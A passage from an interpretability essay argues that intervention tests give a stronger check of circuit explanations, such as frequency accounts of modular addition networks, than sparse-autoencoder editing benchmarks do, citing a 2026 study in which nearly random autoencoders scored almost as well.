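Defenders of the inference can reply that a description has to predict the effects of interventions as well as recur. Knowing only that a network adds numbers doesn't let us predict what happens if we delete all the neurons with frequency 3, but the account in terms of frequencies does. In the example with $n = 7$, the deletion removes one cosine from the sum, so the correct answer's lead over its closest rival should shrink from 3.5 to about 1.6, and the network should still answer correctly. For a pizza circuit, the size of the drop should also depend on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are. The shared algorithm may therefore be enough to explain why the network still answers correctly, but predicting the lead for a particular pair could require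 knowing which circuit the network uses.

This reply works only if the intervention test is hard to pass by chance. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting values, with a similarity of at least 0.8. They used the latents to edit single facts in Gemma 2 2B, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as the city's language. These autoencoders scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for ordinary ones and about 0.6 for ones with completely random directions.

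The test allowed a search through more than 70,000 latents for a combination that produced the desired edit. A list that long will contain useful combinations even if few of its latents match features the network uses. The test of the frequency account is harder to pass, because the account specifies in advance which neurons to delete and how much the lead should shrink.
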